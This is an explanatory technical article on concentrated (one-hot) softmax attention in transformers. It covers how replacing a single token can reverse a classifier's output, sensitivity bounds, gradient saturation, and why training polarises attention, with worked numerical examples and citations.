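# Disproportionate token influence under one-hot attention: how one token can decide a transformer's output

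## Attention, and what it means for it to be one-hot

A transformer is a neural network that splits its input into pieces called tokens and mixes information between them through attention. Today's large language models are transformers, and so are many text and image classifiers. In some of these models, one token has far more influence on the output than the rest, and replacing that token alone can reverse the model's prediction. This dependence starts in the attention mechanism, where each component divides a fixed amount of weight among the tokens. When nearly all the weight goes to one token, the others contribute almost nothing to the result. One-hot attention is the limiting case, in which one token has a weight of 1 and every other token has a weight of 0. The term comes from the one-hot vector, a list of numbers with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else.

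### From tokens to attention weights

In text, a token is usually a word or a fragment of a word. BERT, a text model that many classifiers build on, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). For each token in the vocabulary, the model stores an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original transformer for machine translation, with 512 numbers in each embedding. Most transformers add a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence, because attention alone does not account for order.

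A token's embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, but the meaning of many words depends on context. In an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", where "it" means the chicken. If "wide" replaces "tired", "it" means the road instead. Attention brings in the information from other positions that the model needs to represent "it" properly.

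The calculation begins with three learned matrices, which turn the vector at each position into three new vectors. The query belongs to the position that is gathering information. The keys belong to the positions it might gather from, and the model compares the query with each of them. The value vector holds what a position will contribute if it receives any weight. To compare a query $q$ with the key $k_j$ of token $j$, the model takes their dot product (it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results) and divides by the square root of their length $d_k$:

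$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The number $s_j$ is the token's score, or logit. The division keeps scores from getting too large. If the entries of $q$ and $k_j$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. For vectors with 64 entries, a typical dot product is therefore about 8 in size, and dividing by 8 brings it back to about 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this step, large dot products would push softmax, the next function, into a region where its gradients are extremely small, which slows learning.

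Softmax turns the scores into attention weights. It raises the constant $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The weights are positive and sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the weights.

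The output is then the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

$$o = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

For simplicity, suppose each value vector is a single number, +1 for the first token and −1 for the other two. With even weights, the output is about −0.33, so it has the same sign as the two-token majority. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the output is about +0.33, so the first token determines the sign even though its weight is well below 1.

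### Heads, layers and the CLS token

One set of query, key and value matrices makes up an attention head. A transformer runs several heads side by side, each with its own matrices and therefore its own attention weights over the same tokens. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads. They reasoned that a single head has to average over whatever it attends to, whereas several heads can pick up different information from different positions.

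The heads' outputs do not replace the vector at the position that is gathering information. The model adds them to it, and this addition is the skip connection, or residual connection. In a simplified form that Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) use in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, one layer with $H$ heads computes

$$x_{\text{new}} = f\Big(x + \sum_{h=1}^{H} o_h\Big)$$

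where $x$ is the position's old vector, $o_h$ is the output of head $h$, and $f$ is a small network that works on each position separately. Whatever the heads contribute, $x$ itself stays in the sum.

A full model stacks these layers, and each takes the vectors from the layer below as input. The original transformer uses six to encode the source sentence. BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads, and Jurafsky and Martin report that language models have from 12 to 96 or more layers. From the second layer on, the vector at each position already mixes information from several tokens, so a head that attends to only one position may still pick up information from others.

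A classifier has to give one answer for the whole input. To do this, BERT adds a token called CLS to the start of every text. CLS has no meaning of its own, but its vector collects information from the text layer by layer. A final component then turns the CLS vector from the last layer into a probability for each label. (This component is usually called the "classification head", though it has nothing to do with attention heads.) To choose between positive, negative and neutral, it multiplies the vector by a matrix with three columns and applies softmax to the three results. An alternative is to average the final vectors of all the tokens. This has some support, since *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision-making models, cites work showing that the CLS vector discards useful information which other tokens and the middle layers still hold.

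In a one-layer classifier, the $x$ in the formula above is the CLS embedding, which is identical for every input and so carries no information about the text. The prediction therefore depends on the text only through the heads' output at the CLS position. With one head, that output is a single vector $o$, and if the head puts nearly all its weight on one token, $o$ is very nearly that token's value vector.

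### One-hot, low-entropy and hard attention

Attention is low-entropy when most of the weight lies on a few tokens. One-hot attention is the extreme case, where one token has all the weight. Softmax can get arbitrarily close to this but cannot reach it, because $e$ raised to any power is greater than zero. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) describe the exceptions in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*: a softmax weight can be exactly 0 only where the design prevents attention to a position, and exactly 1 only where there is a single position to attend to.

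Theorists often work with the limit itself, hard attention, in which the head gives all its weight to the token with the highest score, the max-logit token. If tokens tie for the highest score, unique-hard attention picks one by a fixed rule, such as the leftmost, while average-hard attention splits the weight equally among them, so its weights are one-hot only when there is no tie. Amiri and colleagues treat unique-hard attention as what softmax approaches when one score far exceeds the others. They defend it as a model of real systems partly because studies of trained language models keep finding heads that focus on few positions.

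A hard-attention head takes its value from one token, but it selects that token by comparing the scores of all of them, so a change at any position can change its output. Amiri and colleagues give the example of checking whether a string of bits consists entirely of ones. A single hard-attention head can do this by attending to a zero if the string contains any.

The output a head must produce also doesn't determine how concentrated its attention weights must be. If every value vector equals the required output, any attention weights will produce it. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) starts from the fact that the same output can be an even average of many value vectors or a copy of one.

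### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the largest weight. Varre and colleagues use it to score the heads of pretrained language models, averaging the share of attention that goes to the max-logit token over many texts. Entropy takes in the whole distribution:

$$H = -\sum_j a_j \log_2 a_j$$

The entropy $H$ is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. It is 0 for one-hot attention and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 n$, when $n$ tokens share the weight equally. The quantity $2^H$ is easier to picture because it is the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy.

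| Weights over ten tokens | Largest weight | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on each | 0.10 | 3.32 | 10 |
| 0.5 on one, the rest shared equally by nine | 0.50 | 2.58 | 6 |
| 0.5 on each of two, 0 on eight | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 0.99 on one, the rest shared equally by nine | 0.99 | 0.11 | 1.1 |

The largest weight and the entropy agree on the even distribution in the first row and the peaked one in the last. The two middle rows have the same largest weight, 0.5, but different entropies, because the remaining weight is spread over nine tokens in the second row and held by a single token in the third. (Softmax could only approach the zeros in the third row.) The largest weight is the more direct measure of whether one token can decide an output, while entropy better shows how many tokens share the attention.

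Both describe only the attention weights. A token's effect on the output also depends on its value vector, and some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a lot of weight on most inputs but contribute little to the output.

### How large a lead one token needs

How far must a token's score stand above the others before attention is nearly one-hot? Take ten tokens, and let one of them lead nine equal rivals by a gap $g$. Its weight is

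$$a = \frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + 9}$$

If one token's attention score exceeds the scores of nine other tokens by the same gap $g$, its weight is $e^g/(e^g + 9)$. A weight of 0.5 requires a gap of about 2.2, and a weight of 0.9 requires about 4.4. For a weight of 0.99, $e^g$ has to be 99 times 9, or 891, so $g$ is about 6.8. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, a modest difference between scores becomes a large ratio between weights. With ninety-nine other tokens instead of nine, the gap needed for a weight of 0.99 rises only to about 9.2.

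A gap of 6.8 is still far larger than we would expect by chance. With the scaling that Vaswani and colleagues introduced, and on their assumption that query and key entries are independent, scores vary by about 1 around their mean. If ten such scores follow a bell curve, the highest exceeds the second highest by only about 0.5 on average. So a head with weights near one-hot has normally developed them in training. Training can do this by making the query and key vectors longer, which multiplies every score. Multiplying the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0 by five gives 10, 5 and 0, which raises the first token's weight from 0.67 to 0.993 without changing the ranking. Yang and colleagues deliberately use the same effect to make soft attention imitate hard attention, by dividing the scores by a small number, the temperature, before applying softmax.

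### The other meaning of "sparse attention"

Varre and colleagues also call low-entropy attention "sparse", which can be confusing because engineers use "sparse attention" for a way of saving computation. Full attention compares every position with every other, which for 1,000 tokens means a million comparisons per head. Vaswani and colleagues already suggested restricting each position to a neighbourhood of fixed size. Neighbourhoods of 100 tokens reduce the count to about 100,000, but information from far away then needs several layers to arrive.

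In such a design, someone chooses in advance which pairs to skip, but a head can still divide its weight among the remaining pairs in any way, including evenly over all 100 neighbours. In trained concentration, the model computes every score and no rule excludes any token, but the learned matrices concentrate the weight on one token. The disproportionate token influence discussed here comes from trained concentration.

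Three questions remain. The first is why a head comes to rely on one token. The attention formula allows even weights as readily as peaked ones, but Varre and colleagues find that training with softmax tends to produce peaked ones. The second is what happens to the output when someone replaces that token. The third is what limits the damage, since most transformers have many heads, several layers and skip connections around them.

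## What changing one token does to an attention head

The effect of replacing one token has an exact formula. If token $j$ is replaced, its new key changes the score from $s_j$ to $s'_j$ and the weight from $a_j$ to $a'_j$, and its value vector changes from $v_j$ to $v'_j$. The formula assumes that the query and the other tokens' keys and values stay the same. This holds exactly in a one-layer classifier, where the query comes from the CLS token and each key and value depends only on the token at that position. It generally fails from the second layer on, because the vectors at other positions may already contain information from the changed token.

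### The replacement formula

When one weight changes, the others have to change too, since they all sum to 1. But the others all change by the same factor. The ratio between the weights of two other tokens, $i$ and $k$, is $e^{s_i - s_k}$, and token $j$'s score does not appear in it. The weighted average of the other tokens' values is therefore the same before and after the replacement:

$$m = \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{a_i}{1 - a_j}\, v_i$$

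The head's output is a mixture of this average and the value of token $j$:

$$o = a_j v_j + (1 - a_j)\,m = m + a_j (v_j - m)$$

The new output has the same form with $a'_j$ and $v'_j$, and subtracting one from the other gives

$$o' - o = a'_j (v'_j - m) - a_j (v_j - m)$$

The second term removes the old token's pull on the output. Alone, it would move the output from $o$ to $m$, which the head would produce without token $j$. The first term adds the new token's pull, moving the output from $m$ to $o'$. Each pull is a weight multiplied by the difference between a value and $m$, so a token has no pull if its value equals the average of the rest, even if its weight is large, and almost none if its weight is close to zero, even if its value is very unusual.

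If the new token happens to get the same score as the old one, then $a'_j = a_j$, the average $m$ cancels, and the change is simply $a_j(v'_j - v_j)$. Under even attention over $n$ tokens, that is $(v'_j - v_j)/n$. In general the new weight follows from the change in score:

$$\frac{a'_j}{1 - a'_j} = e^{\,s'_j - s_j}\, \frac{a_j}{1 - a_j}$$

Each extra unit of score multiplies the odds $a/(1-a)$ by about 2.7. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a paper on interventions inside language models, gives the approximation that a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once its score has risen by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. That is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01 and 6.9 for a weight of 0.001.

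The total change is also limited, because the head's output is always a weighted average of value vectors. Replacing a token can move the output no further than the largest distance between any two of those vectors, including both the old and new ones.

### A vote among ten tokens

Let each value be a single number again, +1 for one label and −1 for the other, and let the sign of the output decide the prediction. Ten tokens all vote +1, so the output is 1 however the head divides its attention. Now replace one of them with a token that votes −1. The other nine still average $m = 1$, the old token's pull was zero, and the formula reduces to

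$$o' = 1 - 2a'_j$$

Under even attention, the new token has a weight of 0.1 and the output is 0.8, so it keeps the sign of the other nine tokens. If the new token has a weight of 0.99, the output is −0.98, so it takes the new token's sign. The sign flips when the new token's weight $a'_j$ exceeds one half. Varre and colleagues measured such flips in trained classifiers and found that replacing a single token easily reverses the prediction of a softmax model with one layer and one head.

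The threshold of one half assumes that all votes have the same size and that the other nine tokens agree. If the new token's value is −3 instead, the output is $1 - 4a'_j$, and a weight above 0.25 is enough to make it negative. At −9, uniform attention brings the output to zero. If six of the other nine tokens vote +1 and three vote −1, then $m$ is 1/3, and an opposing token of ordinary size again needs only a weight above 0.25. Concentrated attention makes it possible for one token to flip the output even when all the others agree, but a close vote can flip without it.

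The threshold also follows from the sign of the output. Softmax divides by a positive total, which does not change the sign, so the output has the same sign as $\sum_i e^{s_i} v_i$. In this sum, each token's value has weight $e^{s_i}$. Nine tokens with the same value and a score of 0 have a total weight of 9, so a single token with the opposite value outweighs them once its score exceeds $\log 9$, about 2.2. In a real classifier the values are vectors, and only their components along the direction separating the two labels affect the prediction. The skip connection adds a constant, which shifts the threshold a little in favour of one label.

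### Why weight alone does not measure influence

Much of the published work on this algebra comes from efforts to save memory during text generation. While a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache, which takes up a lot of memory on long inputs. Deleting tokens from the cache can save memory, but choosing them well requires knowing how much each deletion would change the output. Deletion is the first half of a replacement. It changes the output from $o$ to $m$, a change of size $a_j \lVert v_j - m \rVert$, as Shijo and Yoshihama (2026) show in *A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction*.

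Goel, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CAOTE*, had already derived the same quantity in terms of the current output:

$$\frac{a_j}{1 - a_j} \lVert v_j - o \rVert$$

The two expressions are equal because $v_j - o = (1 - a_j)(v_j - m)$. *PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026) uses the second form and also multiplies the change by the matrix that carries the head's output into the rest of the model, since a large change in the head's output may become a small one there. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a token matters only if it receives a non-negligible weight and its value differs from the current output.

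Shijo and Yoshihama prove that a token's direct contribution to the sum, $a_j \lVert v_j \rVert$, can differ from the effect of deleting it by as much as $a_j \lVert m \rVert$, so it can be a poor measure of the token's importance. In the unanimous vote, a token with a weight of 0.99 contributes 0.99 of an output of 1, but deleting it changes nothing because softmax redistributes its weight to nine other tokens with the same value.

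Experiments on cache deletion suggest that values matter, but much more on some tasks than others. Shijo and Yoshihama deleted 70% of the context tokens from the cache of the language model Qwen3-8B, using a rule that combines predicted attention with the length of the value vector. Without the value vector's length, the average score fell from 77.95 to 58.22 on RULER, a test of retrieval from long texts, but only from 47.59 to 46.06 on LongBench, a broader set of tasks. Bilal and colleagues got most of their improvement from predicting which queries would come next, and using the exact deletion effect added little.

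These studies cover only half of what a replacement does, because deleting a token can remove evidence but can't add evidence for another label. In the unanimous vote, all of the harm comes from the new token's pull.

### Who holds the top score afterwards

When attention is close to one-hot, the result of replacing a token depends mainly on which token has the highest score afterwards. Suppose ten tokens all have a value of +1, and one scores 6.8 higher than each of the other nine. Its attention weight is 0.99, and each of the others has a weight of about 0.0011.

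First, suppose we replace the leading token with another that also gets the top score. Both weights in the formula are then close to 1, so $m$ nearly cancels and the output changes by roughly $v'_j - v_j$. If the new token has value −1 and the same score, the output goes from 1 to −0.98. Varre and colleagues describe this case when they say that a one-hot head ignores everything except the max-logit token and is therefore highly sensitive to changes in it.

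If the new token instead gets a low score, its weight is close to zero and the output moves to $m$, whatever the new token's value is. How $m$ weights the remaining tokens depends on the gaps among their scores, which have not changed. If nine tokens remain with equal scores, $m$ is their plain average, so a head that was close to one-hot on this input now spreads its attention evenly over them. If one remaining token scores well above the others, attention moves to that runner-up. For instance, with scores of 12, 6 and eight zeros, the top token has a weight of 0.997 and the runner-up 0.002. Replacing the top token with one that scores 0 raises the runner-up's weight to 0.98. This kind of replacement therefore reverses the prediction only if the remaining tokens, with these weights, already favour the other label. If all the tokens favour the same label, replacing the most important one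 in this way leaves the prediction unchanged.

The third possibility is that the change happens at a position whose attention weight was close to zero. Removing the old token then has almost no effect. If the new token also gets a low score, the output barely changes, and this is the only case in which that happens. But if it gets the top score, the output moves almost all the way to the new token's value. In the ten-token example, someone who wants to reverse the prediction can use any of the nine low-weight positions and doesn't need to know which position has the top score.

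Replacing a token that a head ignores can therefore change the head's output, if the new token scores higher than the one the head attends to. The same holds for the hard-attention head that looks for a zero in a string of ones. Attention weights show which tokens a head reads, but not which tokens could change its output if replaced.

A high-scoring leader makes it harder for a new token to flip the output's sign. In the example, the leader's exponentiated score is 891 and eight of the ignored tokens have exponentiated scores of 1. To turn the output negative, a new token at the ninth position therefore needs a score above $\log 899$, or about 6.8, which is roughly the leader's own score. It needs about 11.4 to get a weight of 0.99. If the other nine tokens all scored 0, the sign would flip at 2.2. Concentrated attention therefore protects a prediction against low-scoring new tokens but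 exposes it to high-scoring ones.

Whether suitable replacement tokens exist depends on the vocabulary. In a one-layer classifier, the query at the CLS position is always the same, so every vocabulary token has a fixed score and a fixed value at each position. The best replacement can therefore be found by searching a list for the token with the largest product of $e^{s}$ and its contribution toward the opposing label. A head that has learned to detect strong evidence for both labels will presumably have some high-scoring tokens for each.

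### Small changes: the value path and the score path

The formula also covers changes that are too small to count as a new token, such as a slight shift in an embedding or a slightly brighter patch of an image. A small change at position $j$ alters both the value and the score. If we write $dv_j$ and $ds_j$ for these small alterations, the output changes by

$$do = a_j\, dv_j + a_j (1 - a_j)(v_j - m)\, ds_j$$

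The first term, the value path, is the effect of changing the content at position $j$ while the attention weights stay fixed. The second, the score path, is the effect of shifting weight towards or away from position $j$ while the content stays fixed. The table gives the factors that depend on the token's weight.

| Weight of the changed token | Value path, $a_j$ | Score path, $a_j(1 - a_j)$ |
|---|---|---|
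| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The score path is strongest when a token's attention weight $a_j$ is one half. In the one-hot limit it vanishes for every token, because $1 - a_j$ goes to zero for the chosen token and $a_j$ goes to zero for all the others. The value path remains only for the chosen token, where a small change in value passes straight through to the output.

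Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) prove the same limit in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, and their version also covers small changes to the query. They tested it by randomly lengthening and shortening the query and key vectors in a small transformer trained to add numbers. Noise of a few percent reduced accuracy only slightly when they applied it only to heads whose largest attention weight was at least 0.95. The same noise in heads whose largest weight was below 0.70 accounted for most of the loss of accuracy. This fits the theory, but Menary, Kaski and Freitas note that the less concentrated heads may simply be more common or more important to the model.

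### How steep a single head can be

The local Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity as the largest factor by which a function can magnify small changes near a given input. Ordinary attention has no global Lipschitz constant, meaning that no finite bound on this factor holds for all inputs. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) prove this in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* with an example that also shows where attention is most sensitive.

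They let each token be a single number $x_i$ and set one of them to zero. At that position the query is zero, so all $N$ scores are zero and the weights are all equal. Then they change this token slightly. In this case the query changes as well, which the replacement formula does not allow for. The derivative of the output at that position is

$$\frac{1}{N} + c \cdot \text{Var}(x)$$

where $c$ comes from the query and key weights and $\text{Var}(x)$ is the variance of the tokens. If the tokens are ten times as far apart, the variance is a hundred times as large, and nothing limits how far apart they can be. The reason is that a slightly non-zero query gives widely spaced tokens very different scores, and attention swings at once from an even split to the tokens at one end. The derivative blows up at a point where all the tokens tie. For a bounded set of inputs a Lipschitz constant does exist,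 though it depends on how large the inputs can be. A finite vocabulary gives such a set.

Kim and colleagues' result is about the worst case. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, ask how sensitive a head is given the attention weights it actually has. They start with the Jacobian of softmax, the matrix that says how each weight responds to a small change in each score. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the largest and second-largest weights, they prove that the Jacobian can magnify a small change in the scores by at most

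$$x_1 (1 - x_1 + x_2)$$

This bound is about 0.02 for weights of 0.99 and 0.01. It reaches its maximum, 0.5, when attention is split evenly between two tokens. For an even split among ten tokens it is 0.1, because each weight is small. The bound is therefore low when attention is concentrated on one token or spread evenly over many, and high when it is divided between two.

Yudin and colleagues prove the bound by considering the change in scores that softmax magnifies most. They show that this change raises the top score and lowers or leaves unchanged all the others, with the changes summing to zero. The top weight gains most when only the runner-up's score is lowered, and that worst case gives the expression above. Across the heads and layers of ViT-L, a large vision transformer that takes image patches as its tokens, the bound differed from the true value by 3.5% on average, compared with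 85% for the best earlier bound.

For a whole head, they obtain

$$\text{local Lipschitz constant} \;\le\; \lVert W_V \rVert \left( \lVert P \rVert + 2\, \lVert X \rVert^2\, \lVert A \rVert\, \max_i J_i \right)$$

Here the double bars measure how much a matrix can stretch a vector. $W_V$ is the value matrix, $X$ holds the input vectors, and $A$ combines the query and key matrices. $P$ holds the attention weights of all positions, one row for each, and $J_i$ is the softmax factor for row $i$, which the earlier bound limits. The two terms in the brackets correspond to the value path and the score path. Yudin and colleagues conclude that the constant falls when every row becomes highly concentrated, and they offer this as a partial explanation of why concentrated attention can have a stabilising effect. (The same reasoning led them to JaSMin, a penalty that holds the softmax factor down during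 training.)

Their cautious wording is justified. An upper bound can fall without the true constant falling by as much. The maximum is taken over all rows, so a single position that splits its attention between two tokens can keep it high. Concentration can also increase $\lVert P \rVert$, which is close to 1 when attention is even but can reach $\sqrt{N}$ when every position attends to the same token, or 14 for the 196 tokens in their vision experiments. A small change in that token's value then appears in all 196 outputs. This increase matters less for a one-layer classifier, which uses only the output at the CLS position.

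### Steady away from ties, steep near them

These results are consistent with the voting example, in which the most concentrated head was the easiest to reverse, because a local Lipschitz constant only describes small changes. In the vote, the output depends on the newcomer's score through an S-shaped curve. Against nine tokens with a score of 0, a newcomer that votes −1 brings the output to 0.8 if its score is 0, to zero at about 2.2, to −0.8 at about 4.4, and to −0.98 at 6.8. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so a small change in score there makes almost no difference. But replacing a token can take the score from one flat part to the other in a single step, and the slope at the starting point doesn't indicate how far away the other flat part is.

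How steep the curve is also depends on how the head becomes concentrated. Larger query and key matrices drive the scores apart, which shrinks $J_i$, but they also enlarge $\lVert A \rVert$ because $A$ is made from them. The table follows three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 as the scores grow, and multiplies Yudin and colleagues' softmax bound by the growth in $A$. The last column does the same for two tokens with equal scores.

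| Scores multiplied by | Largest weight | Softmax bound | Bound × multiplier | Bound × multiplier at a two-way tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.013 | 0.067 | 2.5 |

Doubling the scores makes attention more concentrated but slightly raises the product of the multiplier and the softmax bound. Multiplying them by five lowers the softmax bound so much that the product falls well below its starting value. The product keeps falling as the multiplier grows, because the softmax bound shrinks exponentially as the gap widens while the multiplier grows only linearly. At a tie there is no gap to widen, so the head becomes steeper in proportion to the multiplier. The limit of this process is hard attention, which is flat with respect to the scores except at ties, where it jumps.

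Menary and colleagues call such a jump "circuit collapse", after the circuits, or chains of heads, that researchers have traced in trained transformers. It happens when noise changes the scores enough for another token to score highest. Noise in the keys can cause this, but noise in the length of the query cannot do so by itself because it multiplies all the scores by the same amount, which preserves their order. In their addition model, 1% of concentrated attention patterns switched to another token once the noise reached 11%. In two variants of the model, the same share switched at 7.5% and 5.5%. Most of these heads were therefore far from a tie, at least on the tested inputs and for random noise. A deliberately chosen token is a much harder test, because whoever chooses it can look for a score that causes a switch.

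### What gradients miss

The flat parts of the curve also make gradients an unreliable measure of token influence. In the earlier example of ten unanimous tokens with one leader at a weight of 0.99, replacing an ignored token with an opposing one that takes a weight of 0.99 changes the output by −1.98. That is almost 900 times as large as the change of about −0.002 predicted by a linear estimate, which uses the derivative at the original input. The score path contributes nothing to the estimate because the old token's value equals $m$, and the value path contributes 0.0011 times −2.

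*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the general problem as saturation, where the gradient with respect to an input is near zero but larger changes to that input still affect the result. Attention has two separate causes of this. The first is that the token's weight is close to 0 or 1. The second is that moving weight from one token to another makes no difference if both have the same effect on the output. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) analyses this second cause. The gradient through the score can then be near zero even when the output depends strongly on the attention weight itself. This happens at every position when all the tokens support the same label, as in the unanimous vote.

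The error also occurs in real language models. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate what would happen if one internal vector took its value from a different input. Kramár and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that it misses many effects, especially those of keys and queries, and that the linear approximation is particularly poor where softmax is saturated. They recompute the attention weights exactly for each changed key or query and use the linear estimate only for the rest of the model. Recomputing the weights for all keys and queries takes less computation than running the model twice. Another remedy is to average the gradient along a path between the two inputs, so that the average includes the steep part of the curve. For a single replacement in a small classifier, it is simpler to make the replacement and run the model again.

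## Why training concentrates softmax attention on one token

Attention close to one-hot normally develops during training. On some tasks, this happens because a single token holds the answer. Varre and colleagues study cases where many attention patterns would work equally well, and find that gradient descent still tends towards the concentrated ones.

### The value–softmax model

Their model keeps only the last step of an attention head. It has $p$ tokens, each with a score $s_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, and its output is

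$$\beta = V\,\text{softmax}(s) = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

where the matrix $V$ has the value vectors as its columns and $a_i$ are the attention weights. (Varre and colleagues use the letters the other way round, with $a$ for the scores and $s$ for the weights.) There are no queries, keys or embeddings. Training adjusts the scores and the value vectors directly, as free numbers.

The loss depends only on $\beta$. Any attention weights can give the same loss if the value vectors fit them, so the loss doesn't favor concentrated attention. If training still ends near one-hot attention, the cause must be the path that training takes. Machine learning researchers call a preference that arises this way an implicit bias.

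For a choice between two labels, Varre and colleagues use the logistic loss

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta_* \cdot \beta}\right)$$

where $\beta_*$ is a fixed direction that stands for the correct label. The further the output lies along $\beta_*$, the lower the loss. Each token's value vector has its own component in that direction, $u_i = \beta_* \cdot v_i$, or $u = V^\top \beta_*$ for all tokens at once. We can think of $u_i$ as the token's usefulness, since it measures how strongly the token's value supports the correct label. The weighted average of the usefulness, $\bar u = \sum_i a_i u_i$, is equal to $\beta_* \cdot \beta$, so the loss falls exactly when $\bar u$ rises.

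Gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Gradient flow is the limit of this process as the steps become infinitely small, so that the parameters change continuously. Time $t$ in gradient flow corresponds roughly to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

### Tokens with above-average usefulness gain attention

The equations of motion follow from the value path and the score path of the previous section. Moving $v_i$ a little way along $\beta_*$ raises $\bar u$ by $a_i$ times that distance, and raising the score $s_i$ changes $\bar u$ at the rate $a_i(u_i - \bar u)$. The loss falls at the rate

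$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\bar u}}$$

as $\bar u$ increases, and this $\gamma$ is also the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. If $\beta_*$ has length 1, gradient flow therefore follows

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = \gamma\, a_i \qquad\qquad \frac{ds_i}{dt} = \gamma\, a_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

(The main text of the paper prints both equations with a minus sign, but the derivation in its appendix gives the plus signs used here.)

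The difference $u_i - \bar u$ in the second equation causes the polarization. A token's score rises if the token is more useful than the current average and falls if it is less useful. So even a token that supports the correct label, with a usefulness of 0.2, loses attention if the average is 0.3, because moving its weight elsewhere would lower the loss.

The first equation turns this into a feedback loop. Every token's usefulness grows in proportion to the attention it receives, because training makes the largest corrections to the value vectors the model uses most. A token with a small lead gains attention, which makes its value vector improve faster and widens its lead. The average also rises, so more and more of the other tokens fall below it.

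Varre and colleagues compare this with replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory. There, the share $x_i$ of a population that belongs to type $i$ changes according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

where $f_i$ is the type's fitness and $\bar f$ is the average fitness of the population. Types above the average spread and types below it decline, even if they reproduce well in absolute terms. Usefulness takes the place of fitness in attention, but the comparison is loose in two respects. Usefulness is not fixed, because it grows with the share of attention. And in the replicator equation the logarithm of a share changes at the rate $f_i - \bar f$, whereas a score, which is the logarithm of a weight up to a shared constant, changes at that rate multiplied by $a_i$. A token that has already lost most of its attention is therefore hardly pushed down any further, and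 the last stretch towards one-hot attention is slow.

### Three tokens, step by step

In a small example, three tokens A, B and C start with equal scores and with usefulness 1, 0 and −1. These usefulness values represent a random start in which A's value vector happens to point towards the correct label and C's away from it. The average usefulness is 0 and $\gamma$ is 0.5. With a step size of 1, the first step raises A's score by 0.5 × 1/3 × 1, or about 0.17, leaves B's unchanged, and lowers C's by about 0.17. The usefulness of all three tokens rises by the same amount, about 0.17, because their weights are still equal.

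After this step, A has a weight of 0.39, B of 0.33 and C of 0.28. B now has a usefulness of 0.17, so it supports the correct label, but it starts to lose attention because the average has risen to 0.28. The usefulness gaps also start to widen, because A now receives larger corrections than B, and B larger ones than C. The table continues the calculation.

| Time | Weights of A, B, C | Usefulness of A, B, C | Probability of the wrong label, $\gamma$ |
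|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.0, 0.0, −1.0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.39, 0.33, 0.28 | 1.2, 0.2, −0.8 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.44, 0.32, 0.24 | 1.3, 0.3, −0.7 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.49, 0.30, 0.21 | 1.5, 0.4, −0.6 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.71, 0.19, 0.11 | 2.4, 0.8, −0.4 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.92, 0.05, 0.03 | 4.8, 1.1, −0.2 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.967, 0.020, 0.013 | 7.1, 1.2, −0.2 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.982, 0.011, 0.007 | 9.4, 1.2, −0.1 | 0.0001 |

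Attention concentrated on A because A was slightly ahead at the start. With different random numbers, it would have concentrated on B or C. The task didn't require attention to concentrate on one token. If the scores had stayed equal, the three value vectors would have improved together and the loss would still have gone to zero.

Most of the concentration happens early, while the model still makes sizeable errors. The leading token's weight rises by 0.38 between times 0 and 10, but by about 0.015 between times 1,000 and 10,000.

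### What the theorems prove

Varre and colleagues prove that the three-token pattern holds for any number of tokens, under two assumptions about initialisation. All scores start at zero, so attention is uniform, and no two tokens are equally useful. A random initialisation satisfies the second assumption almost surely. The tokens are numbered from 0 in decreasing order of initial usefulness.

Varre and colleagues' first theorem shows that the tokens keep their initial ranking by usefulness throughout training, and that the attention weights follow the same ranking. The usefulness gap between any two tokens also keeps growing, which they call repulsion.

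The proof looks at two tokens $i$ and $j$, with $i$ the more useful, and tracks the product

$$\Phi = (u_i - u_j)\left(e^{-s_j} - e^{-s_i}\right)$$

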